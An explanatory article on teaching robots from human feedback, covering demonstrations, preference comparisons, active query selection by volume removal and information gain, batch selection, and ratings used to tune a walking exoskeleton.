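# Teaching robots with preferences, ratings, language and interventions

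## Background: from human feedback to a robot policy

The field of robot learning from human feedback studies how to change a robot's behaviour using people's reactions to it, without anyone writing new code. A person can show the robot a movement, choose the better of two movements, grade a single one, say what was wrong with it, or take over the controls while the robot is running. Software then uses that input to change how the robot acts. Much of the research is intended for people without technical training, such as the owner of a household robot or the wearer of a powered exoskeleton. The methods differ in how much effort they require from that person and how much the robot can learn from each response.

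### Policies, rewards and action values

When a robot arm carries a full mug of coffee from a counter to a table, its software reads the cameras and joint sensors many times a second and each time sends a command to the motors. The readings describe the *state*, and the command is the *action*. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. The sequence of states and actions in one trip from counter to table is a *trajectory*.

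A *reward function* scores behaviour by how well it serves what the person wants. With the mug, the score might go up for a quick trip and down for every degree of tilt. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use a form that is standard in the field, a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · f(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, f(ξ) is a list of its measurable features (time taken, greatest tilt, distance from the laptop on the table), and w is the list of weights. The designers pick the features beforehand, but the robot doesn't know the weights, because someone late for work and someone with a new carpet would weight time and tilt differently. If the designers left out a feature that the person cares about, no choice of weights can make up for it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot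 Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) therefore has a neural network learn the whole score from scratch.

The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. A sharp turn of the wrist may incur no immediate penalty but still have a low action value, because the coffee spills half a second later.

Two procedures produce most policies. *Behaviour cloning* adjusts the network until its actions match the person's in recorded demonstrations. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* gives the usual objective, which adds up ‖u − π(x)‖² over all recorded pairs of a state x and an action u, where π(x) is the policy's action in that state. *Reinforcement learning* needs a reward function instead. The robot, or a simulation of it, tries actions, scores the results and shifts its policy towards actions with higher value. This trial and error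 takes time and may be unsafe next to a person, so Mehta and Losey instead compute a high-scoring trajectory by constrained optimisation.

### The trouble with demonstrations

A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. In principle it could carry the mug on request, but the roboticist Bıyık says in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that engineers still collect hundreds of good demonstrations for each new task, usually by *teleoperation* (steering the robot by remote control).

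*Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that teleoperation takes about 48 seconds of human time per demonstration, including resets, or two hours for 150. In *Learning Where it Matters*, Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) needed between 2.3 and 2.75 hours per 100 episodes on tight-fitting tasks such as stacking LEGO bricks, and discarded the failures, including 55 on the hardest task. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation required two people at once and yielded 38 episodes per person-hour, compared with 214 for filming a person doing the task by hand. Each paper promotes a replacement for teleoperation, which gives its team a reason to give high estimates of the time teleoperation takes, but their figures agree to within a factor of about two.

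Teleoperating a robot takes skill as well as time. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had people steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Six novices who saw the hand in its ordinary shape succeeded in 53.3% of their trials, after practising until they had succeeded 20 times. Four experts with the same view succeeded in 90.0%. A walking robot is harder still to teleoperate. After ten minutes of instruction, the one novice in *HumanoidUMI* (2026) completed one valid coffee delivery in ten minutes of teleoperation, compared with 61 using a device that records demonstrations without the robot.

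A novice's successful demonstrations can also be less useful for training than an expert's. In a LEGO-stacking task run by Hausdörfer and colleagues, the novice failed about as often as the expert (27 times against 30). Yet a policy trained to imitate the novice's successful episodes succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with 60% for one trained on the expert's. The novice moved more slowly and less uniformly, and often solved the task in different ways, so the network was trained on conflicting examples. On a shelf-stocking task the gap was only 34% against 38%, and one novice is too few to show which gap is typical.

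Some of this difficulty comes from remote control rather than from demonstrating itself. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten people try three interfaces that were new to them, with a minute's practice per task. With one interface, participants pulled the arm by a handle while a webcam tracked their other hand so that the robot's fingers could copy its movements. They produced 481 successful demonstrations this way, compared with 151 using a smartphone-based teleoperation system and 28 using a purely camera-based one. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, likewise found that users needed less practice to guide an arm by hand than to teleoperate it (p = 0.038). However, Kim and colleagues' participants found hand guidance more physically demanding, and it requires someone to stand beside the robot.

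A robot that faithfully copies a demonstrator, even a skilled one, may learn the wrong behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drive, and that in risky situations people consistently lean towards or away from risk, even where this is suboptimal.

Copying has another weakness, even with perfect demonstrations, because small errors can compound. Suppose the cloned policy carries the mug a centimetre to the left of where the person carried it. The camera image now differs slightly from every image in the training data, so the next action is a little worse, and the arm drifts towards states for which it has no examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step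 in the states that the expert visited, then over T steps on its own its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, where the loss at each step is at most 1. The T is squared because the policy has T chances to make a first error and may then keep making errors for up to T steps. At 20 actions a second, a five-second trip with the mug takes 100 actions. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per trip if errors did not affect later steps, but the bound allows 10.

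Ross and colleagues' remedy, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the performance gap between the policy and the expert then grows in proportion to T instead of T². The method requires the expert to stay available throughout training.

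The T² bound assumes that a policy can reproduce the expert's exact action most of the time, which is realistic for moves in a board game but not for motor commands, which are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that on some tasks with continuous actions the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert is smooth and predictable and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof constructs hard cases, so a mug-carrying arm would not necessarily behave this way. In their simulations the error shrank with *diffusion policies*, which can represent several ways of acting in the same state, and shrank further when the policy committed to short sequences of actions at a time. Demonstrations that spread widely around the expert's path limit the problem even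 for plain behaviour cloning.

### Easy answers that carry little information

A *preference comparison* does not require the person to use the controls. The robot shows two trips with the mug and she names the better one, so her answer does not depend on how well she can control the robot. A *rating*, meaning a score or grade for one trajectory, requires her to watch only one. Each answer contains less information than a demonstration, which shows an entire movement. A choice between two options carries at most one *bit*, the amount of information that settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Bıyık concedes that a robot may therefore need more rounds of easy feedback than demonstrations, and that so many rounds are impractical for ordinary users.

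Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, tested replacing most demonstrations with comparisons in a study of 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each taught a robot arm to reach a goal around an obstacle, once with five keyboard demonstrations and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. Many struggled with the keyboard. Participants judged the robot trained partly on comparisons better at the task (p = 0.0201). In many cases the robot trained only on demonstrations did not even attempt to reach the goal, and in several of these its learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

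The same participants did not find the comparison system easier to use (p = 0.297). The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one person found the pairs hard to interpret. The study never gave people comparisons without demonstrations. In simulation, where a program answered in place of a person, learning without a demonstration took 10 to 25 more comparisons than starting with one.

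### Feedback as a noisy choice

A robot that learns from demonstrations, comparisons and a shouted "stop" together needs a common way to interpret them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats anything the person does as a choice among several options. It assumes that she has a reward function in mind, which the robot cannot observe, and that she tends to choose options that lead to high reward. Her choices are therefore evidence about that reward function. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer must decide what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

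| What the person does | Options open to her | Behaviour that her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | The trajectory she picks |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory she demonstrates |
| Pushes the moving arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that suits the setting | Any trajectory consistent with her words |
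| Switches the robot off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |

Pressing the off switch stops the robot, but it can also be treated as a choice, in which the person preferred a motionless robot to whatever the robot was about to do. Treating feedback as a choice is harder when the designer doesn't know what the options were. In a comparison both options are known, but for a demonstration or a push the designer has to guess what the person was choosing among, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

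"Tends to pick" needs a formula, and the usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). Better options are exponentially more likely, and worse ones still occur. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At zero she picks at random, and as it grows she approaches someone who always picks the best option. For two trajectories A and B this gives the *Bradley-Terry model*:

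P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the result. The *probit* or *Thurstone model* starts from a different picture, in which the person perceives each reward with its own random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2σ, and

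P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [R(A) − R(B)] / (√2σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (Bıyık's overview prints this model with the noise still inside the expression, which is not yet a probability.)

Either model can supply the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability P(w) for each candidate set of weights and, after a series of answers, computes

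P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The product assumes that the answers are independent given the reward. It can also include demonstrations and corrections, each with its own likelihood.

### One answer, worked through

Suppose the robot with the mug considers only two reward functions, "careful" and "hurried", and gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the careful reward a slow, level trip scores 3 and a fast, tilting one scores 1. Under the hurried reward the slow trip scores 1 and the fast one 2. The person watches both and picks the slow trip. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if the careful reward is the true one and 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 if the hurried one is. So

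P(careful | slow trip chosen) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

and the hurried reward falls to 0.23. A second answer of the same kind, about a new pair with the same scores, would bring the careful reward to 0.91. The probit model with σ = 1 gives 0.79 after the first answer, hardly a different conclusion. The robot began with one bit of uncertainty and this answer removed about a fifth of it, because a person in a hurry would sometimes choose the slow trip as well.

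The assumed reliability matters far more than the choice of model. With β = 0.1, the same answer raises the probability of the careful reward only to 0.54, while with β = 5 it raises it to 0.99. If designers overrate the person's reliability, the robot will treat an answer given in a moment of inattention as almost conclusive evidence. Real problems have more than two candidate rewards, which often makes the exact calculation intractable, so programs approximate the probabilities or use only the single reward that best fits the answers.

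Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula as the description that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, nearly optimal. The formula treats errors as random, but people also lean systematically towards or away from risk, and Bıyık's group has also worked with cumulative prospect theory, a model of biased choice from behavioural economics. People also give praise and blame according to what they expected of the robot, so the same trip with the mug might earn approval from one person and a complaint from another who wants exactly the same thing. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

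Each answer contains little information, so it helps to choose the questions carefully. In *active learning*, the learner uses its current probabilities to choose the next question, typically the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Asking a person to compare two trips wastes her time if every candidate reward predicts the same answer. Asking a question she cannot answer also wastes her time. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car asking whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which would halve the range of possible speeds but is not a distinction a person can make. The robot can choose the kind of feedback to request in the same way. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were the best choice later, for fine-tuning.

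## Choosing which two robot motions a person should compare

From 200 recorded trips with the mug, a robot could make 19,900 different pairs, but its owner might answer only thirty questions before she loses patience. The robot therefore needs an *acquisition function* to score the questions it could ask. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed *volume removal* for comparisons of robot motions, and it became a popular choice. Two years later, Sadigh and other colleagues showed that a question can get the top volume-removal score and still teach the robot nothing. They instead scored questions by *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty after it hears the answer.

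### Removing volume from the belief

The robot has to find the weights w in the reward R(ξ) = w · f(ξ). Only their relative sizes decide which of two trips scores higher, so the method limits w to a length of at most 1. Before the first answer, every w within that limit is equally likely. The candidates fill a disc if there are two features and a ball if there are three.

Suppose the person picks trajectory A over trajectory B, and let ψ = f(A) − f(B) be the difference between their features. A candidate w fits her choice if w · ψ is positive. The line w · ψ = 0 cuts the disc in half through its centre. Candidates on the positive side keep their probability. The method multiplies the probability of each candidate on the other side by exp(w · ψ), which gets smaller as w · ψ becomes more negative. The volume removed is the total probability lost before the robot rescales what remains.

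The robot has to choose the pair before it knows the answer. Let p(A) be the probability that she picks A, averaged over all the current candidates. If she does pick A, her answer removes 1 − p(A) of the belief. The 2017 rule looks for the pair with the best worst case:

maximise the smaller of 1 − p(A) and 1 − p(B)

The highest possible value is 0.5, when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Sadigh and colleagues used an optimiser to construct both trajectories from scratch rather than picking pairs from existing recordings. It adjusted the starting state and every action within the limits of the physics.

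Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) tested the method on a simulated car with five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. A program with hidden weights answered the questions without error. Sadigh measured progress by *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. Volume removal gave better alignment than a method that drew two candidate rewards at random and showed the best trajectory for each. It also beat a search through a fixed set of pairs (p < 0.0001 for both). When the learner could choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produced them, the fixed set did just as well.

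Sadigh then had people use the system, which started from a belief that already favoured sensible driving. Each person answered ten questions and then rated the car's behaviour. They preferred driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that people could make the car drive in their own way. Sadigh attributed this to the features and the simulator. Because of the starting belief, the study also gives little evidence of how well the system would learn from ten answers alone.

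### A top score for a useless question

The earlier robot, which gives the "careful" and "hurried" rewards a probability of 0.5 each, could show the person any of three pairs of motions. In the first pair, she would pick A with probability 0.9 if she is careful and 0.1 if she is hurried. The second pair is the slow trip and the fast one, with the probabilities worked out earlier. The third is the same trip twice.

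| Pair | P(A) if careful | P(A) if hurried | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear contrast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| Slow trip (A) and fast trip (B) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 bits |
| The same trip twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal scores the identical pair as highly as the clear contrast, and slightly higher than the slow and fast trips. But a person's answer to the identical pair is random, regardless of what they want.

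The volume scores in the table use a version of the rule that averages over the two possible answers, 1 − p(A)² − p(B)². Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that under this version no question can ever beat a set of identical trajectories. (Their printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging over the candidates, which would give the clear contrast only 0.18. The formula their software optimises averages first, and the theorem holds for it.)

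Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice because the optimisation has many local peaks. The software usually got stuck on one of them before it reached the identical pair, so a better optimiser would have led the robot to ask worse questions.

### Information gain

A person's answer can be hard to predict because the robot does not know what she wants, or because she finds both options equally good and chooses more or less at random. Volume removal favours questions with either kind of unpredictability, but the robot can learn only from the first kind.

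To separate them, Bıyık and colleagues use *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two answers has an entropy of 1, and a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy the robot expects after the answer:

gain = H(w) − average over answers of H(w | answer)

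This is awkward to compute directly, because it requires a new belief for every possible answer to every possible question. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. The gain equals the average of log₂[P(w | answer) / P(w)], and by Bayes' rule the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(answer | w) / P(answer). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

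The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer, and the second is her own uncertainty when she answers, given what she wants. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the clear contrast and 1 − 1 = 0 for the identical pair.

In practice the robot draws M candidate weight vectors from its belief and computes

gain ≈ (1/M) × sum over answers and candidates of P(answer | w) × log₂[ P(answer | w) / p(answer) ]

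where p(answer) is the average of P(answer | w) over the M candidates. This takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The formula has no separate bonus for easy questions. The question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour yields almost no information, because the second term nearly cancels the first. A question with an obvious answer also yields little, because the first term is close to zero.

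Neither rule plans ahead. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so the robot picks the best next question each time. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that this greedy choice stays provably close to the best sequence for information gain, because a question adds less information if the robot already has other answers. They withdrew the guarantee in a later journal paper. These diminishing returns hold for a list of questions fixed in advance, but a particular answer can make the next question more valuable. Volume removal does have such a guarantee, but only for the volume it removes, and a pair of identical motions can score highly on that measure while teaching the robot nothing.

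### Simulated users and real ones

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car, a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a user for each one. The learner chose its questions from 500,000 pairs generated beforehand. It learned faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated users also made significantly fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain than on those chosen by volume removal, and slightly fewer than on random ones. The difference was largest early on, when a wrong answer can mislead the learner most. Because the simulated users erred in the way the learner's choice formula assumed, the simulations could not test what happens when that formula is wrong.

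The researchers ran a better test with real people, recruiting 15 for the simulated car and tosser and 12 for the physical Fetch arm. They did not report whether the participants had worked with robots before. The participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. For the car and the tosser, it produced significantly more of these pairs than information gain did.

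At the end, the car and tosser participants watched one trajectory based on each learned reward and chose the one that suited them better. In both tasks they favoured the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out the Fetch arm, the only physical robot in the study, because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. People found the information gain questions easier to answer with the arm, but the researchers didn't check whether it had learned what they wanted.

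### A third answer, and when to stop

People sometimes want to say that two trips are about equally good. Bıyık and colleagues add that option with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. The probability of picking A becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

with the corresponding formula for B, and "about equal" takes the remaining probability, (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B). With δ = 1, the value in their experiments, two trips with the same reward get the answer "about equal" 46% of the time. If their rewards differ by 3, the figure falls to 10%.

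The third option reduced wrong answers in the simulations and sped up learning under both rules. It also keeps identical trajectories from getting the top score on volume removal, because the three answers to such a pair are not equally likely. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, since discarding them slowed learning in the three robot tasks, though it made little difference in the abstract one. Real people differ in how small a difference they notice, so the researchers also drew δ at random between 0 and 2 for each simulated user, without giving the learner its value, and three answers still worked better than two. In the studies with real people, though, participants had to choose one of the two trajectories.

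The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. The robot asks the question with the highest net value, and stops when that value is negative. Suppose the mug robot can ask only about the slow and the fast trip, the penalty is 0.05 bits per question, and the person picks the slow trip every time. The expected gains of successive questions are 0.30, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.04 bits, so the robot stops after three.

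Their theorem states that this rule is optimal, but the proof covers only further questions that the robot has fixed in advance. A robot that uses each answer to choose the next question can sometimes do better by continuing after the rule would stop. Even if the next question provides slightly too little information to justify its cost, the answer may reveal which follow-up will be very informative. Setting the cost is also hard, since nobody knows how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time. The researchers tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and found that the rule stopped close to the best point on 100 others. They did not test the rule with people.

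### Starting from a demonstration

A robot that knows nothing about the reward uses up many questions finding the right region of the ball. Palan and colleagues' method *DemPref*, which the 15 people described earlier used to train a Fetch arm, begins with a demonstration instead. It sets the initial belief to

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β × w · [sum of the demonstrations' features])

so weights that give the demonstrations a high reward start out more likely. This is a rough approximation. A full calculation would also consider what else the person could have shown, and how much reward each w gives to those alternatives.

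In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for the car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for the reaching arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one for the lander, but for the car they did so only in the first few questions, and for the arm learning was slower with three than with one. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several mediocre ones concentrate the robot's belief in the wrong place.

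A variant, *iterated correction*, includes the demonstration among the options. The first question offers it alongside two new trajectories, and the person's favourite carries over to the next question, so she always has at least one reasonable option. The variant helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, the robot learned more from ten questions with the variant than from 25 without it when the demonstration was poor, and as much as from about 20 when it was good. Palan and colleagues also asked simulated users to rank all the options instead of naming the best, and the robot learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a favourite out of five.

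The journal paper by Bıyık and colleagues combines DemPref with information gain and gives a proof that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen it can choose more informative questions. In the proof, information means how certain the robot becomes, and people's demonstrations are assumed to fit the Boltzmann formula. In practice, a robot can become more certain of the wrong weights, as the arm with three mediocre demonstrations shows.

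### Ten questions at a time

Choosing good questions takes time, as the 45-second waits in Palan and colleagues' study showed. Longer motions lengthen the wait because the optimiser has to set every action of both trajectories. That takes 20 numbers for a simulated car that receives steering and acceleration commands five times, but would take 1,400 for a five-second motion of a seven-joint arm commanded 20 times a second.

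Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the wait between questions by generating a large pool of random trajectory pairs beforehand and choosing ten questions from it at once. The robot then updates its belief once per batch instead of once per answer. The average time per question fell from 79–189 seconds to 4–6 seconds. Several people with similar tastes could also answer the same batch at the same time.

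When the robot chooses ten questions at once, it can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth. If it simply picks the ten pairs with the highest scores, many of them will be almost the same question. Finding the exact best combination is impractical, since even a shortlist of 200 pairs contains about 22 quadrillion possible batches of ten. In *successive elimination*, the best of the shortcuts in the 2018 paper, the robot repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and deletes the less informative one until ten remain.

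Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use a more principled tool, the *determinantal point process* (DPP). This is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members differ from one another. Give each question a score q for its information gain, and each pair of questions a similarity s between 0 and 1, based on how close their feature differences ψ are. In the simplest setting, the probability of choosing questions 1 and 2 together is proportional to

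q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two questions are more likely to be chosen together if their scores are high and less likely if they are similar, and the probability is zero if they are identical. Suppose questions 1 and 2 are each expected to provide 0.5 bits of information and have a similarity of 0.95, while question 3 is expected to provide 0.4 bits and has a similarity of 0.2 to question 1. Questions 1 and 2 get a relative weight of 0.006, and questions 1 and 3 get 0.038, so the second pair is about six times as likely to be chosen even though question 3 has a lower score than question 2.

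For larger sets, the expression becomes the determinant of a matrix with the squared scores on its diagonal and the similarities, scaled by the scores, everywhere else. Each question can be pictured as an arrow whose length reflects its score and whose direction reflects its content. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, so it is largest when the questions have high scores and differ in content. Biyik and colleagues look for the most probable batch instead of drawing one at random. Since finding it exactly is also NP-hard, they add one question at a time, always choosing the one that increases the volume most.

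Biyik and colleagues tested the method on the car, the tosser, the Fetch arm, the lunar lander and a simulated swimmer, using 100 random reward functions per task and programs that answered without error. Each run used 60 comparisons, or 90 for the lander. The DPP method learned fastest in four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the lander. Batch methods took about three seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when questions were optimised one at a time, which was too slow to run on the Fetch arm. They acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours batches, because only the batch methods chose from a ready-made pool.

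The accompanying study with people is the one from 2018. Ten people aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulators before, each answered 150 questions for the car and 150 for the tosser. The researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tosses. With the tosser, the method could pick up different aims, since three people wanted the capsule in the near basket while others wanted it in the far one. The questions were chosen by successive elimination with volume removal, so the study did not test the DPP method or information gain on people.

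The group has put its batch methods into *APReL*, a Python library for active preference-based reward learning. Researchers can combine these methods with different acquisition functions, including volume removal and information gain, and run them on any simulator that follows the OpenAI Gym interface standard.

### How many answers does it save?

Bıyık claims in an overview of the field that active learning reduces the data needed tenfold. The early experiments by Sadigh, by Bıyık and Sadigh, and in the 2019 paper on easy questions don't establish that figure. The papers plot alignment against the number of questions and test whether one method beats another, but none reports a tenfold reduction in answers. A reader could estimate a ratio from their curves, but it would depend on the task and the target level of alignment.

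Palan and colleagues give the clearest ratios. Their robots needed two to about three and a half times as many comparisons without a demonstration as they did after one. The saving comes from the demonstration, since the robots chose their questions actively in both conditions. The batch papers report savings above tenfold, but in computing time per question, and batching tends to require more answers.

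Active selection does not always help. On the lander and tosser tasks, constructing each question from scratch performed poorly because the optimiser got stuck. The batch methods avoided this by searching a fixed pool. For a task with four to six features, a person using such a robot will probably have to answer dozens of questions unless she starts with a demonstration.

### What the score leaves out

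Choosing questions by information gain favours learning every weight precisely, even weights that don't affect the robot's behaviour. If the mug's route never passes near the laptop, the weight on distance from the laptop has no effect on the trip, but a question about it can score as highly as a question about tilt. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) instead treats two rewards as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour, or rank behaviours in the same way, so the robot doesn't ask questions just to tell them apart. The designer must then decide which differences count, since one that has no effect in this kitchen may matter in another.

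The score also depends on the assumed choice model, because the second term of the formula predicts how well the person can answer. Suppose the rewards of two trips differ by only 0.1, in favour of A if she is careful and of B if she is hurried. With β = 1, the model predicts that she would choose correctly 52.5% of the time, and the gain is 0.002 bits. If that value describes her but the designer sets β to 50, the prediction rises to 99.3% and the gain to 0.94 bits, so the robot will ask the question even though her answer will be little better than a guess. Bıyık and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation of their method. The method can learn β and δ along with the weights, but this takes much more computation unless it is done approximately.

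Even a perfect choice model cannot supply a feature that the designers left out. All these experiments used short lists of features written by hand. The tosser's were distance thrown, greatest height, number of flips and distance from the nearest basket. In the ten-person driving study, one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses. The robot could record that both gave collisions less weight, but it had no feature for what the second considered a near miss. Gaussian processes and neural networks can replace the weighted sum with a more flexible reward, and the robot then has more to learn from each answer.

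## Ratings and rankings: tuning a walking exoskeleton

Someone who tries two walks in a powered exoskeleton may prefer the second and still never want to repeat either. Her comparison records only which of them was better. If she also grades each walk, the software can learn which ones to avoid. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, used both kinds of answer to map what individual wearers like. (The name stands for Region of Interest Active Learning.)

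### Four settings and 1,750 gaits

Li and colleagues worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft designed to let people with paralysed legs walk without crutches. Its 12 motorised joints move the hips, knees and ankles. Software computes a complete walking pattern, or *gait*, from four settings. The team allowed ten step lengths, seven step durations, five limits on how far the pelvis rolls from side to side and five on how far it pitches forwards and back, which gives 1,750 possible gaits.

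Earlier work with Atalante searched for each wearer's favourite gait. Such a search soon concentrates on gaits close to the best one so far and reveals little about the rest. Li and colleagues wanted to know what a wearer would think of the whole range of gaits, and accepted less detail around the favourite.

A weighted sum of the settings cannot describe such opinions well. If longer steps add to the reward, the longest step always gets the highest reward, even if the wearer is most comfortable with a medium one. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with a Fetch arm that played mini-golf. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores and then compared pairs of shots. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of a shot, so the best shot according to a weighted sum always went towards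 a corner of the area within reach. After 15 actively chosen comparisons, the weighted sum predicted 62% of people's answers to new questions, compared with 74% for a *Gaussian process*. A Gaussian process trained on random comparisons also predicted only 62%. On average, people rated the final shots 3.4 out of 9 for the weighted sum and 6.9 for the actively trained Gaussian process. Each person answered only five test questions, so the accuracy figures are rough.

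ROIAL also uses a Gaussian process. The model gives every gait a its own unknown utility f(a) and assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities. Before any feedback, the utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which the correlation between two gaits a distance d apart is

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Two gaits one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three length scales it drops to 0.01, so an answer about one gait changes the estimates for its neighbours and hardly affects distant ones. For each gait, the model gives a best estimate of the utility and a standard deviation for the uncertainty in that estimate.

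The software models comparisons with the same logistic formula as before, using f in place of the weighted sum. After each walk the software approximates the updated belief with a new normal distribution, centred on the most probable utilities. To save time, it does this for a random 500 of the 1,750 gaits.

### Turning grades into thresholds

Wearers could give a gait one of four grades:

- "Very bad" meant that it felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the person never wanted to repeat it.
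- "Bad" meant that she disliked it without feeling unsafe or uncomfortable.
- "Neutral" meant that she would be willing to try it again.
- "Good" meant that she would happily walk that way for a long time.

Coding these grades as 1 to 4 and treating them as measurements would assume that the step from "very bad" to "bad" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good". Li and colleagues treat them as *ordinal* data, for which only the order is certain. Three thresholds, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, divide the utility scale into four intervals, one for each grade. A person who made no errors would give the grade whose interval contains f(a). For a real person, the model uses

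P(grade y) = g((b_y − f(a)) / c) − g((b_{y−1} − f(a)) / c)

where g(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), c is the amount of noise in the grades, and the outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, c is 0.5, and a gait has a utility of 1.2. The most likely grade is "neutral", at 43%. "Bad" has a probability of 32%, because 1.2 is close to the lower threshold, while "good" has 17% and "very bad" 8%.

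A choice among four grades can carry up to two bits, twice the maximum for a comparison. Comparisons are still useful because they can separate two gaits with the same grade. More grades could carry more information, but Li and colleagues expected people to find them harder to use and to rate less reliably.

### Staying away from bad gaits

The software chooses each new gait by information gain, counting what it expects to learn from both the grade and the comparison with the previous walk. Left to itself, this rule could repeatedly send the wearer into gaits that she hates, simply because the model is unsure how much she hates them. ROIAL therefore considers only gaits that satisfy

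estimated utility + λ × standard deviation > b₁

where b₁ is the threshold between "very bad" and "bad". The gaits that pass make up the *region of interest*.

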